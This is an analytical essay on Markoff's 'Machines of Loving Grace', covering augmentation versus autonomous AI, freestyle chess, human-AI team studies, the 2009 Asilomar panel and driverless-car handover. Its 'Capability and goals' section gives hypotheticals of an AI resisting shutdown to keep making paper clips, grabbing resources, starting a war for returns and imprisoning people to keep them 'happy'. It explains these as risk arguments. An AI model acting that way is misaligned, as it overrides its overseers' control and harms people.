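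Walter Isaacson took up the same theme a year later in *The Innovators* (2014), a history of computing from Ada Lovelace to Watson. He compares the search for machines that think by themselves with Licklider's symbiosis, and favors symbiosis because he thinks it has produced more. That argument does not depend on an ethical preference for keeping people involved, but later results could overturn it more easily than they could an ethical argument.

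Nicholas Carr was the most skeptical of the group. In *The Glass Cage* (2014), he distinguished technology-centered automation, in which engineers give the computer every task it can do and leave people the rest, from human-centered automation, which starts with people's strengths. His main concern was for people who keep their jobs. Airline pilots who spend most of a flight watching screens, for example, get little practice flying by hand. This concern applies even when designers keep a person in the system, so it is close to Markoff's about drivers and GPS.

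The contrast between McCarthy and Engelbart was useful to all of these writers. It gave an abstract subject two founders with laboratories a short drive apart, and it turned a story about technical progress into one about a choice that readers could be asked to make. Vocke ends his commentary by asking them which of the two is more likely or desirable. The contrast can also be stated briefly. Big Think's *A.I. Versus I.A* reduced the essay to a paragraph, in which computers either enhance the human experience or "completely dispense with it".

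A reporter could also use the contrast to sort new products, but it was least reliable for that purpose. An Inside Higher Ed review of Markoff's book puts driverless cars and programs that grade papers under AI, and phones, tablets and laptops under IA. But a phone can run a program that grades papers. Such a program arguably augments a teacher who uses it to mark a first draft and then spends the time saved with students, even though the review classes it as AI. Markoff kept returning to the contrast, including in a 2020 profile of Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who wants people to keep control of automated systems.

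### Freestyle chess

Chess seemed to prove that a person and a computer together would beat a computer alone. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explains that after losing to Deep Blue he wondered what would happen if people and machines played as partners. In 1998, in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers prevented tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer counted for much. Augmentation improved the players' chess but reduced the value of an expert's skill.

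The famous result came from a "freestyle" tournament that the website Playchess held in June 2005. Anyone could enter, and players could use any computer, book or human adviser. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Hydra, a specialized chess computer entered in 16- and 32-processor versions, was eliminated before the quarterfinals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Most of the teams that lasted longest combined strong grandmasters with computers.

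But two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Playing as ZackS, they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague 2.5–1.5 in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) lists their ratings as 1685 and 1398 and reports that some of their opponents were about 1,000 points stronger. Under the standard rating formula, a player 1,000 points behind can expect to score about one point in 300 games. People suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

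Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), which helps explain what "process" meant. They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from experience or from what their programs agreed on. Each of them then explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones across programs, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions. They also tried to exploit the "horizon effect", in which a program misses something just beyond the number of moves it looks ahead.

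In the decisive game, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of computer games and a move he had found in a correspondence game. Later they rejected a move that nearly all their programs preferred, because they thought another would force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square. This is good evidence that the people contributed something. But calling them weak players is a bit misleading, because although they were weak at ordinary chess, they were very good at using chess programs and had prepared extensively, which many of their opponents probably hadn't.

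Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They compared the same players' results in three kinds of tournament: conventional chess; "centaur" chess, in which people play with computers; and engine chess, in which programs play by themselves after people have chosen and tuned them. The data covered 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*. Chess ability helped players in conventional tournaments but not in those with computers. There, a different skill explained who won, that of getting the most out of the programs, and it was unrelated or even negatively related to chess ability. People affected the results even in engine chess, where they didn't choose the moves.

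One tournament was weak evidence for a general law about people and machines, and the lead of human-computer teams over computers playing alone shrank quickly. In 2006 a team running Hydra won the second freestyle tournament, and four of the eight finalists were programs playing alone. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported that about half of the 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth tournament let their programs play automatically. A program on 32 processors came first without losing a game, five of the ten qualifiers for the final were programs playing alone, and no grandmaster qualified. An entrant called ZackS came 54th.

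Vasik Rajlich, who had written the program that Mission Control was running, won the final a few weeks later with his wife Iweta, also an international master. Mission Control came sixth, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. But Isaacson's statement, in his review of Thompson, that human-machine teams "consistently beat" the fastest machines was too strong for 2013, because a machine had already finished ahead of more than a hundred rivals, many of them such teams.

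Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers, provides a later check. Edwards had just won the world championship when he wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), and he was worried about the game's future. In the championship, he won only two more games than he lost, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Since programs based on neural networks had become widely available, strong tournaments often ended without a single win. Only a few years earlier, Edwards had been able to beat opponents by finding good moves their programs missed.

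Draws alone do not prove that people contribute nothing, because two very strong sides often draw. In the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player argues that people still help by finding errors in opening books and steering opponents toward them. But this takes a lot of time, and the advantage seems small compared with the one in 2005.

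*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern drew a harsher lesson. He thought the period when people improved a chess computer's play had "lasted barely a decade", and that in the board game Go it had lasted a year at most. He criticized Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen for using chess to reassure people about their jobs. When a reader objected that most work isn't like a board game with fixed rules and no hidden information, Gwern answered that Kasparov and Cowen should have said so when the comparison favored them. The objection is right, but it means that chess can't be evidence for augmentation either.

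### Experiments on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provided evidence from a wider range of tasks. The three researchers, all at MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 recent experiments. For each result, they compared a person working with an AI system against whichever did better alone, the person or the system. This demanding test is the right one for the claim that human-machine teams beat machines.

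On average, the combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within them. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination scored about 2.3 points lower. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. A person can do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone, so the result does not mean that AI made people worse.

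Combining people with AI reduced performance when the task was to make a decision, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, and gave significantly better results when it was to create something, such as a piece of text. One plausible reason is that a decision usually has a single answer, which the person either accepts or overrides, whereas someone writing can keep the useful parts of a draft and replace the rest.

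The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. For example, if an AI system is right 90 percent of the time and a person who is right 70 percent of the time overrides it on a random fifth of cases, the pair will be right 86 percent of the time. To improve on the system, the person has to recognize its mistakes, which is hard for someone who is worse at the task. A person who is better at the task is more likely to know when to take the machine's advice.

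This is the most serious problem for the optimistic reading of freestyle chess, because AI systems keep improving. People may eventually get in the way on tasks they now do better than AI, as happened in chess. However, the results are averages over very different experiments, all run before agents that work for hours were common. They also measure only performance. Someone might reasonably keep a person in charge of a decision for accountability, even if that made it somewhat less accurate, and Markoff's ethical argument for augmentation doesn't depend on human-AI teams performing better.

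An experiment from 2025 bears more on employment. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. The study did not test AI alone, so it did not measure what the people added. But it illustrates Markoff's paradox, because the AI clearly augmented the individuals, and an employer could read the same result as a reason to hire half as many.

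### How reviewers received the book

When *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared in August 2015, reviewers could compare it with several other books about automation and jobs. Most preferred its history to its argument. Publishers Weekly called the history "detailed" and "engrossing" but found Markoff's hopeful emphasis on engineers' decisions "muddled and evasive", because the advances he described were plainly meant to eliminate human labor. Kirkus Reviews also thought that he acknowledged that severe job losses were likely but did not fully explore this, and that he spent too long on individual innovators.

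Inside Higher Ed's reviewer thought the biographical approach was the book's strength. Markoff showed small groups making choices under particular economic, organizational and cultural conditions, whereas accounts of technology tend to credit one great person or make progress sound inevitable. The reviewer found the same split in education, where some people want technology to reach more students by replacing teachers, and others want it to strengthen the relationship between teacher and student.

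A reviewer at the blog Afflictor enjoyed the book but rejected its central premise, that society can calmly choose between the two paths. The reviewer gave three reasons. First, if one company or country gains a large economic or military advantage from AI, its rivals will try to copy it. Second, people are driven to solve puzzles, even when the solution may harm them. Third, nobody knows all the consequences at the start. For example, people did not foresee climate change when gasoline cars displaced electric and steam ones.

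Markoff maintains to the end of the book that designers make these decisions consciously. This does not answer any of the three objections. A designer can consciously decide to automate because a competitor is about to, or without knowing what will follow. Markoff also gives an example that is awkward for his position. He quotes Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, as saying that human extinction will probably occur and that technology will likely play a part in it, and then asks why someone who believes this would keep developing the technology.

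## The 2009 Asilomar meeting and Markoff's coverage of superintelligence

Markoff was reporting on the fear of machines beyond human control six years before his book came out. His July 2009 New York Times article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, covered a private meeting of AI researchers held that February at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. The researchers discussed, among other things, whether people might one day lose control of intelligent machines. Most of them thought this unlikely, although the headline suggested otherwise.

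### Why the panel met

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The 25 members, who included Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, talked by phone and email for several months before the weekend at Asilomar.

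AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about losing control of "computer-based intelligences". The panel's terms of reference mention Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, and Vinge's singularity. Markoff later gave a different origin, telling Robohub that Horvitz was responding to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 *Wired* article in which Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, described AI and robotics as threats to human survival. The terms of reference don't mention Joy, but panel member Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon told Markoff in 2009 that he had arrived thinking that both Joy and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looks forward to the singularity, were far off in their predictions.

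Horvitz was concerned about the machines and also about the people who believed in the singularity. He told Markoff that "technologists are replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. As such views became more prominent, he thought AI researchers would eventually have to make a statement of their own.

Markoff wrote that the AI researchers chose Asilomar to evoke the 1975 meeting there, at which biologists set out to agree on rules for genetic engineering. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), however, wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they had picked it mainly because it was a fabulous place for reflection. They shared the biologists' sense of responsibility, but said that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had only recently learned to modify genetic material and had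 halted some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers openly described their field's progress as somewhat disappointing.

### What the panel concluded

In their interim report of August 2009, the chairs described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. One group on the panel suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were.

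*Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), a *New Scientist* article, gives some of the reasoning. The members agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, because they knew of no projects that could lead to self-improving systems. This argument was reasonable in 2009, but it holds only as long as no such project exists.

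The summary also obscured a serious disagreement. David McAllester, who chaired the panel's group on pace and control, took the singularity much more seriously than the summary suggests. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, McAllester thought it would definitely come, possibly within a couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later build a better version of itself, which would do the same in turn. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in ways computers never can.

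Despite their skepticism, panel members wanted safety research into better methods for understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do. Some also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" more carefully, so that researchers could work out which versions were likely and how dangerous each would be.

For the shorter term, the panel recommended more research on machines that work with people, explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and pass control back and forth with a person smoothly. This is very close to what Markoff calls intelligence augmentation. Because the panel was made up of leading AI researchers, its recommendation counts against his 2015 claim that the AI community had mostly been unconcerned with keeping a role for people. He left this recommendation out of his 2009 article, which ran before the chairs published their report.

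The 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* carries two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the report reflected its authors' disappointment that the field had not had a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, mentioned deep learning as a promising area, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge agreed with the panel about collaboration. He thought the most important way to ensure a good outcome was to improve the software and hardware for it and to continue the discussion.

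Arel's warning now looks better than the panel's reassurance. AAAI's approach has also changed. At least seven members of the 2009 panel, including Horvitz and Selman, served on the panel that produced AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a series of video discussions based on that report. Horvitz took part in the first, which was about artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a person.

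### The headline and the article

Markoff opened the 2009 article with scientists "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" who were debating whether to limit research. In their report the following month, the chairs expressed no alarm about the pace of progress and did not recommend limits.

Further down, however, Markoff reported the panel's view fairly. He wrote that the researchers generally discounted highly centralized superintelligences and thought machines were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They were more worried about robots that could kill on their own, the loss of jobs and the criminal use of AI. They asked, for example, what a criminal could do with synthetic speech that passed for a human voice. Fraudsters have since used cloned voices to impersonate people's relatives.

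The scientists were worried, but mostly not about machines outsmarting people. Some readers misunderstood this, as anyone would who saw only the headline and first paragraph of Markoff's article. The Week's *When robots outsmart us* summarized Markoff as saying that AI "may soon be smarter than us", which he had not written. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction. A year later, Bill Hibbard's essay *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* criticized the panel, which it listed with Kurzweil among those trying to soothe the public.

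In 2016 Markoff told Robohub that he had been "really a messenger in that case", and called the panel's eventual report somewhat anticlimactic. His defense is reasonable, since Horvitz did want scientists to respond to the idea of AI running amok, and newspaper editors usually write the headlines. But Markoff could still choose what to put first, and his article began with the alarm.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

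By 2015 more famous people had voiced the fear. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had said that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. The physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates had said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. On May 25, Markoff (2015) answered them in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, a preview of a contest for rescue robots.

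The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded Engelbart under its earlier name, was about to hold the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. DARPA created the contest in response to the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where workers had to flee before they could completely shut it down. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks that would probably take a person less than 10 minutes. The tasks included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, using a drill and climbing stairs.

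None of the robots was fully autonomous. Human operators controlled them over wireless links that DARPA deliberately degraded to imitate communications in a disaster. The degraded links favored robots that could carry out small steps by themselves, such as grasping and turning a door handle.

Markoff wrote the article before the finals, from interviews with the teams, and thought they had made limited progress since the December 2013 trials. The finals mostly supported him. In *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize*, Markoff (2015) described robots that collapsed through doorways, tumbled backward off stairs and toppled over while trying to grasp the valve. They often stood motionless for minutes because of a poor connection. On the first day, seven and a half hours passed before any robot finished the course. Markoff concluded the machines were "decades away" from those in science-fiction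 films.

Despite the falls, he saw clear progress since 2013, and the Korean winner, Hubo, had a clever design that let it either walk or kneel and roll on wheels. Knight (2015) also notes in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* that a couple of robots completed the course. A Robohub article warned that a popular video of the falls was misleading because viewers couldn't see how much the robots had improved or how much people were still controlling them.

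Markoff later remembered the robots' performance in the contest as worse than it was, telling Robohub in 2016 that most of them "couldn't even open a door". The robots he had watched fail at the valve and the stairs had already gotten past the door, which came earlier on the course.

Markoff took the contest as evidence against fears that dangerous machines would arrive soon. His strongest support came from Gill Pratt, the DARPA official in charge, who told him that machine perception had improved extraordinarily in five years but that "cognition", the higher-level processes needed for planning and real autonomy, had progressed little. A machine that cannot plan is unlikely to take over. This was a fair point in 2015, although AI systems have since become much better at reasoning and planning.

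The falls were weaker evidence, for reasons found in Markoff's own article. He notes that the simplest tasks for people, such as taking a quarter out of a pocket, are the hardest for machines. If so, a robot's trouble with a doorknob is very weak evidence of how soon a computer could design software or plan an attack on a network. He also recalls DARPA's earlier contest for driverless vehicles, which shows that a machine's failures on one day are a poor guide to how quickly it will improve. In 2004 no vehicle got further than seven miles along a 150-mile course, yet the next year a Stanford team won the $2 million prize. Thrun, who led the team, told Markoff that his task had been relatively easy compared with the one facing the robots, so progress on robots could well be slower.

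How far away highly intelligent AI is also matters less than Markoff implied. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, criticizes several articles from this period that tried to debunk Musk and Gates by pointing to the limits of AI at the time. He does not mention Markoff, but the criticism applies to Markoff too. Highly intelligent AI could be decades away and still be worth preparing for if making it safe is difficult and takes a long time.

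Markoff found support for augmentation in the contest. Pratt told him that it was about teams of humans and machines, and the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg proposed replacing the singularity with "multiplicity", in which diverse groups of people and machines solve problems together. But Pratt also said that without a person the robots "could hardly do anything at all". On that account, the partnership exists because the robots are weak, which is no reason to keep it once they improve. In freestyle chess, a similar partnership had already lost its purpose quickly.

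### A remark about climbing trees

In the Robohub interview, Markoff supported his skepticism by comparing claims of progress in AI to those of someone who climbs a tree and reports steady progress toward the moon until the tree ends. He credited the comparison to Douglas Hofstadter, whom he called one of the philosophers who originally criticized AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s for promising too much.

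People usually attribute the remark to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, and Markoff's description fits Hubert Dreyfus much better than Hofstadter. Dreyfus published a well-known attack on AI in 1965 and the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, was still a student in the 1960s and did not publish his first book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, until 1979. Markoff probably mixed up the two names. He knew Dreyfus's work, since he credits Dreyfus and John Searle with persuading Terry Winograd that intelligent machines had limits.

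The mistake does not affect the argument that steady improvement can lead to a dead end, which is a good warning against assuming that a trend will continue. But climbers don't know in advance where the tree stops, and the comparison can't be used to predict how far AI will get. In 2016 Markoff thought the comparison still held.

### The singularity in the book

Markoff gave these fears little room in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Perkowitz (2016) reviewed it alongside *The Technological Singularity*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. He found that the singularity appears in Markoff's book "only as a small part of a larger narrative about AI", and that Markoff was more interested in the less dramatic effects AI had already had.

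Markoff is interested in the singularity mainly as something people in Silicon Valley believe. In the *Harper's* excerpt, he writes that it is becoming possible to design humans out of more and more systems, and that celebrating this is fashionable in Silicon Valley. His examples are Kevin Kelly's books and the Singularity Institute. He also quotes an engineer of next-generation robots who had decided not to think about how automation affects people. The engineer believed you just have to do your best for humanity as a whole.

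Markoff mistakenly grouped the Singularity Institute with those who welcomed superintelligence, when it included some of the people most worried about losing control of it. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had spent years warning that a superintelligence could be disastrous for people, and by 2015 the organization had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on preventing such a disaster. The confusion is understandable, because Kurzweil and other enthusiasts spoke at the institute's conferences.

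He also tended to treat self-awareness as the sign of a dangerous machine. In *Harper's* he defines "strong" AI as a self-aware machine with human or greater intelligence, and in the article on the robots he describes Musk, Hawking and Gates as alarmed by "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". None of the remarks he quotes from the three men mentions self-awareness. Tying the fear to self-awareness makes it easier to dismiss, because nobody knows how to build a self-aware machine, or how to tell if they had.

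Markoff was much more worried about people becoming dependent on AI. In his essay for Edge, he compares AI assistants with the Greek slaves who did the Romans' thinking for them, until those in power could no longer think for themselves. He wants designers to build AI that works as a colleague, and suggests a musical accompanist as the model. He ends the essay by saying that the question is about people, "not about the machines, no matter how brilliant they become."

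People could lose a great deal of control by gradually leaving decisions to software that isn't designed to take it from them. This is a serious worry, and it doesn't require any breakthrough. But it doesn't mean that the other danger is unreal or that the machines' abilities don't matter.

### Capability and goals

The main arguments for taking superintelligence seriously do not depend on self-awareness. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would leave people far behind because it could design better machines than they can. His argument does not require the machine to feel anything or to know that it exists.

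Good (1966) begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he added the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought this far too optimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

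The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the problem in more detail in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Brundage explains, Bostrom combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because intelligence is a measure of how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. Someone as intelligent as Einstein could in principle want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, including surviving, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent.

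Suppose a company tells a very capable system to make as many paper clips as possible. The system could resist being switched off just because it works out that it would then make fewer paper clips, even if it doesn't hate people or fear death. More metal and electricity would also help it make paper clips, even if people need them for something else. To reason like this, the system has to represent itself in its plans, but there is no obvious reason why that would require consciousness, since a chess program represents its own pieces without being conscious.

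Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, also locates the danger in the machine's goals. Koch argues that a system might not have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. An investment program whose only goal was returns could bet on stocks that would benefit from a war and then start one. He leaves open whether being able to feel something would change how an AI behaves.

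Bostrom's argument also bears on Markoff's design claim, that designers choose whether to keep people in a system. Bostrom would agree that their choices matter, since most of his book is about how to design a safe superintelligence. But he thinks they could choose well and still fail. Brundage cites an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which people ask an AI to keep everyone safe and happy and it seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The designers meant to serve people but worded the request badly. Markoff mostly asks whether designers care about keeping people in charge, not whether they know how to do it.

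The weaker part of Bostrom's case is speed. He models the growth of a machine's intelligence as

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. At first, human researchers supply most of the effort. Beyond a crossover point the system supplies most of it, so every improvement increases the effort available for the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort grows in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises just as fast as effort does, the system improves only at a steady rate.

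Brundage reports three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that complexity might limit machine intelligence as it limits human intelligence, though he has since become prominent for warning about the risks of AI. These are good objections to a sudden takeover by one machine, but they don't refute the two theses about goals, which would still apply if progress took decades.

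Markoff answered Good by predicting that machines would not design themselves in our lifetime. That prediction can give people a reason not to worry yet, but it does not show a mistake in Good's argument.

### Augmentation as a road to the singularity

Markoff's split between augmentation and autonomous AI suggests that augmentation should at least be the safer tradition. Perkowitz concludes as much in his review, writing that enhancing people "makes it less likely that digital intelligences will dominate". Vinge had already given reasons to doubt this conclusion in 1993.

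Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks could "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. Vinge's language shows that he, like Markoff, connected superintelligence with awareness. But only the first of the four is autonomous AI in the usual sense, and the third is plainly augmentation.

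Vinge called this third path intelligence amplification, which he also abbreviated to IA, and thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to one should be easier than working out what it is and building another from scratch. He wanted researchers to design better interfaces and combine the strengths of computers and artists. He also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, five years before Kasparov tried the idea in León.

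Markoff's 2009 article describes Vinge as the man who popularized the singularity but leaves out this half of the essay, which would have complicated Markoff's thesis. Vinge saw AI and IA as two routes to the same event and expected them to borrow from each other constantly. He didn't recommend one as a way to avoid the other.

Augmentation could lead to superintelligence by helping the people who are trying to build it. A programming tool that doubles an AI researcher's output is augmentation by Markoff's definition, since the researcher still directs the work, but it also brings autonomous AI closer. Even without a superintelligence, a government or company with vastly augmented staff could gain a dangerous amount of power over everyone else. Augmentation keeps some people in control of a system, but those people may not have good intentions.

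Vinge also rejected the idea that society could decide against the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He doubted that developers would accept rules strict enough to make their machines safe, because those rules would also make the machines less capable than their rivals'. His argument is a stronger version of the objection that Afflictor's reviewer later made to Markoff's book. But Vinge wrote that people could still set the initial conditions, although they might not know which ones would help.

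Vinge's practical advice was still fairly close to Markoff's. In his reply to the Asilomar panel almost 20 years later, he continued to put tools for collaboration first. Someone can therefore favor augmentation as the best way to influence the singularity, but Vinge's essay gives no reason to think augmentation will prevent it.

### Autonomy without self-awareness

Markoff's later position was better than his headlines. In the Robohub interview he said he supported the efforts of Musk and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology. He said machine autonomy was becoming a reality in everything from workplaces to weapons and was worth discussing "whether autonomous machines are self-aware or not". He had dropped the condition of self-awareness, which had made the fear easy to dismiss a year earlier.

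Markoff still objected to how the institute presented its case. Some people blamed reporters for illustrating its work with the Terminator, but he thought the institute had partly brought this on itself by talking about "existential risks". He asked what would count as an existential threat if the Terminator didn't. He also thought the field of AI routinely overpromised, and that its pessimists could do this as easily as its optimists. Systems that could see, listen and understand language had improved significantly, but those meant to reason were still taking "baby steps". That description was accurate in early 2016 but later became outdated.

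Markoff's reporting on the DARPA contest had already shown why autonomy deserves separate attention. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told him that cheaper robots tend to have more autonomy than expensive ones. The Roomba, made by a company Brooks cofounded, vacuums a room by itself because the task is simple and mistakes hardly matter. The same company's PackBot costs more and defuses bombs, so a person controls it. Each robot's autonomy depends on what people are willing to let it do unsupervised, which can change without any progress toward self-awareness. The 2026 incidents involving AI agents raised the same question of permission and control, and investigators did not have to settle whether the agents were conscious.

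## The driverless car, the book's example of replacement

The clearest case of replacement in *Machines of Loving Grace* is Google's self-driving car, which Markoff calls a pure AI. He brought the project to public attention in 2010 and doubted for years that it would put driverless cars on ordinary streets. The project became Waymo, a sister company of Google that now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its record is some evidence against the view that keeping people in a system is safer.

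### Markoff in the passenger seat

*Google Test Drives Car that Can Drive Itself*, from Warren Olney's radio program, describes an early ride in which the car merged into heavy freeway traffic in Silicon Valley, left a few exits later and drove through Mountain View. According to Perkowitz, Markoff writes in the book that he found it nerve-racking to "trust the car" at 60 miles per hour. He still admired the engineering. In 2015 he told Bishop that the cars had driven more than a million miles and had been in about 14 accidents, all caused by human drivers.

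Markoff thought ordinary courtesy between drivers would be harder for the car than steering. At a four-way stop, people glance at each other to settle who goes first, and he expected self-driving cars to need a complicated system for negotiating with one another. Google's engineers had already faced a simpler version of the problem. *Adventures in teaching self-driving cars* (Wei, 2013) quotes a *New Yorker* report that most drivers nose into the intersection before the previous car has cleared it. Google's car waited until the crossing was completely clear and lost its place in line, so the engineers programmed it to creep forward as a person would.

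When Bishop asked how likely his four-year-old daughter was to drive or ride in a fully autonomous vehicle in 12 years, Markoff answered, "my sense is zero". He allowed that slow driverless cars might work in city centers, on campuses or in retirement communities. The 12 years are not yet up, and Waymo already has about 4,000 cars and sells more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Markoff was right that no car would soon drive itself everywhere, but he underestimated how far a car that works only in certain cities could spread.

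### The handover problem

Google originally planned a car that would drive itself most of the time and ask a person for help when necessary. It gave prototypes to employees for their commutes and filmed them. In a 2017 *New York Times* report, reprinted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017), Markoff cited two former Google engineers who said the cameras had caught employees climbing into the back seat, climbing out of a window and kissing while the car was moving. A Waymo spokesman disputed the account but agreed that "egregious" behavior, such as rummaging in the back for a laptop, had helped end the experiment. Markoff had also told Bishop that some employees fell asleep.

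Google's next prototype, in 2014, had no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Its top speed was 25 miles per hour, and it had a soft foam front in case it hit someone. Google removed the driver because it could not make the driver a dependable backup. This was a deliberate choice by the designers, which supports Markoff's design claim, but it left people out, mainly for safety.

Engineers call the difficulty of passing control from the car back to the driver the handover or handoff problem. A car that drives well leaves the person with nothing to do except watch for rare mistakes. People are bad at this, and each uneventful mile gives them more reason to trust the car and look at something else. They also get less practice at driving. When the car does need help, it is usually because the situation is unusual, so a poorly prepared driver has to look up, work out what is happening and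 handle the hardest part of the driving.

Stanford researchers found that most drivers who were playing a game on a phone needed more than five seconds to regain control. A car at 60 miles per hour travels 440 feet in five seconds.

Improving the automation can therefore make a car more dangerous. Suppose the car needs help once every 100 miles, and an alert driver misses one request in 1,000. Together they will fail about once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the car until it needs help only once every 1,000 miles, but the driver grows inattentive and misses one request in 50. They now fail about once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. Further improvement eventually solves the problem, but only once the car hardly needs the driver.

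DSHR's Blog (2019) says that the handover to the driver generally gets worse as a car comes closer to full automation, and compares the problem with the Lion Air crash of 2018, which killed 189 people. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX kept pushing the plane's nose down to correct a stall that was not happening. In simulator tests, pilots had about 40 seconds to respond before the dive became unrecoverable. Boeing's test pilots responded in time by using three switches, but they knew the system far better than the Lion Air crew did.

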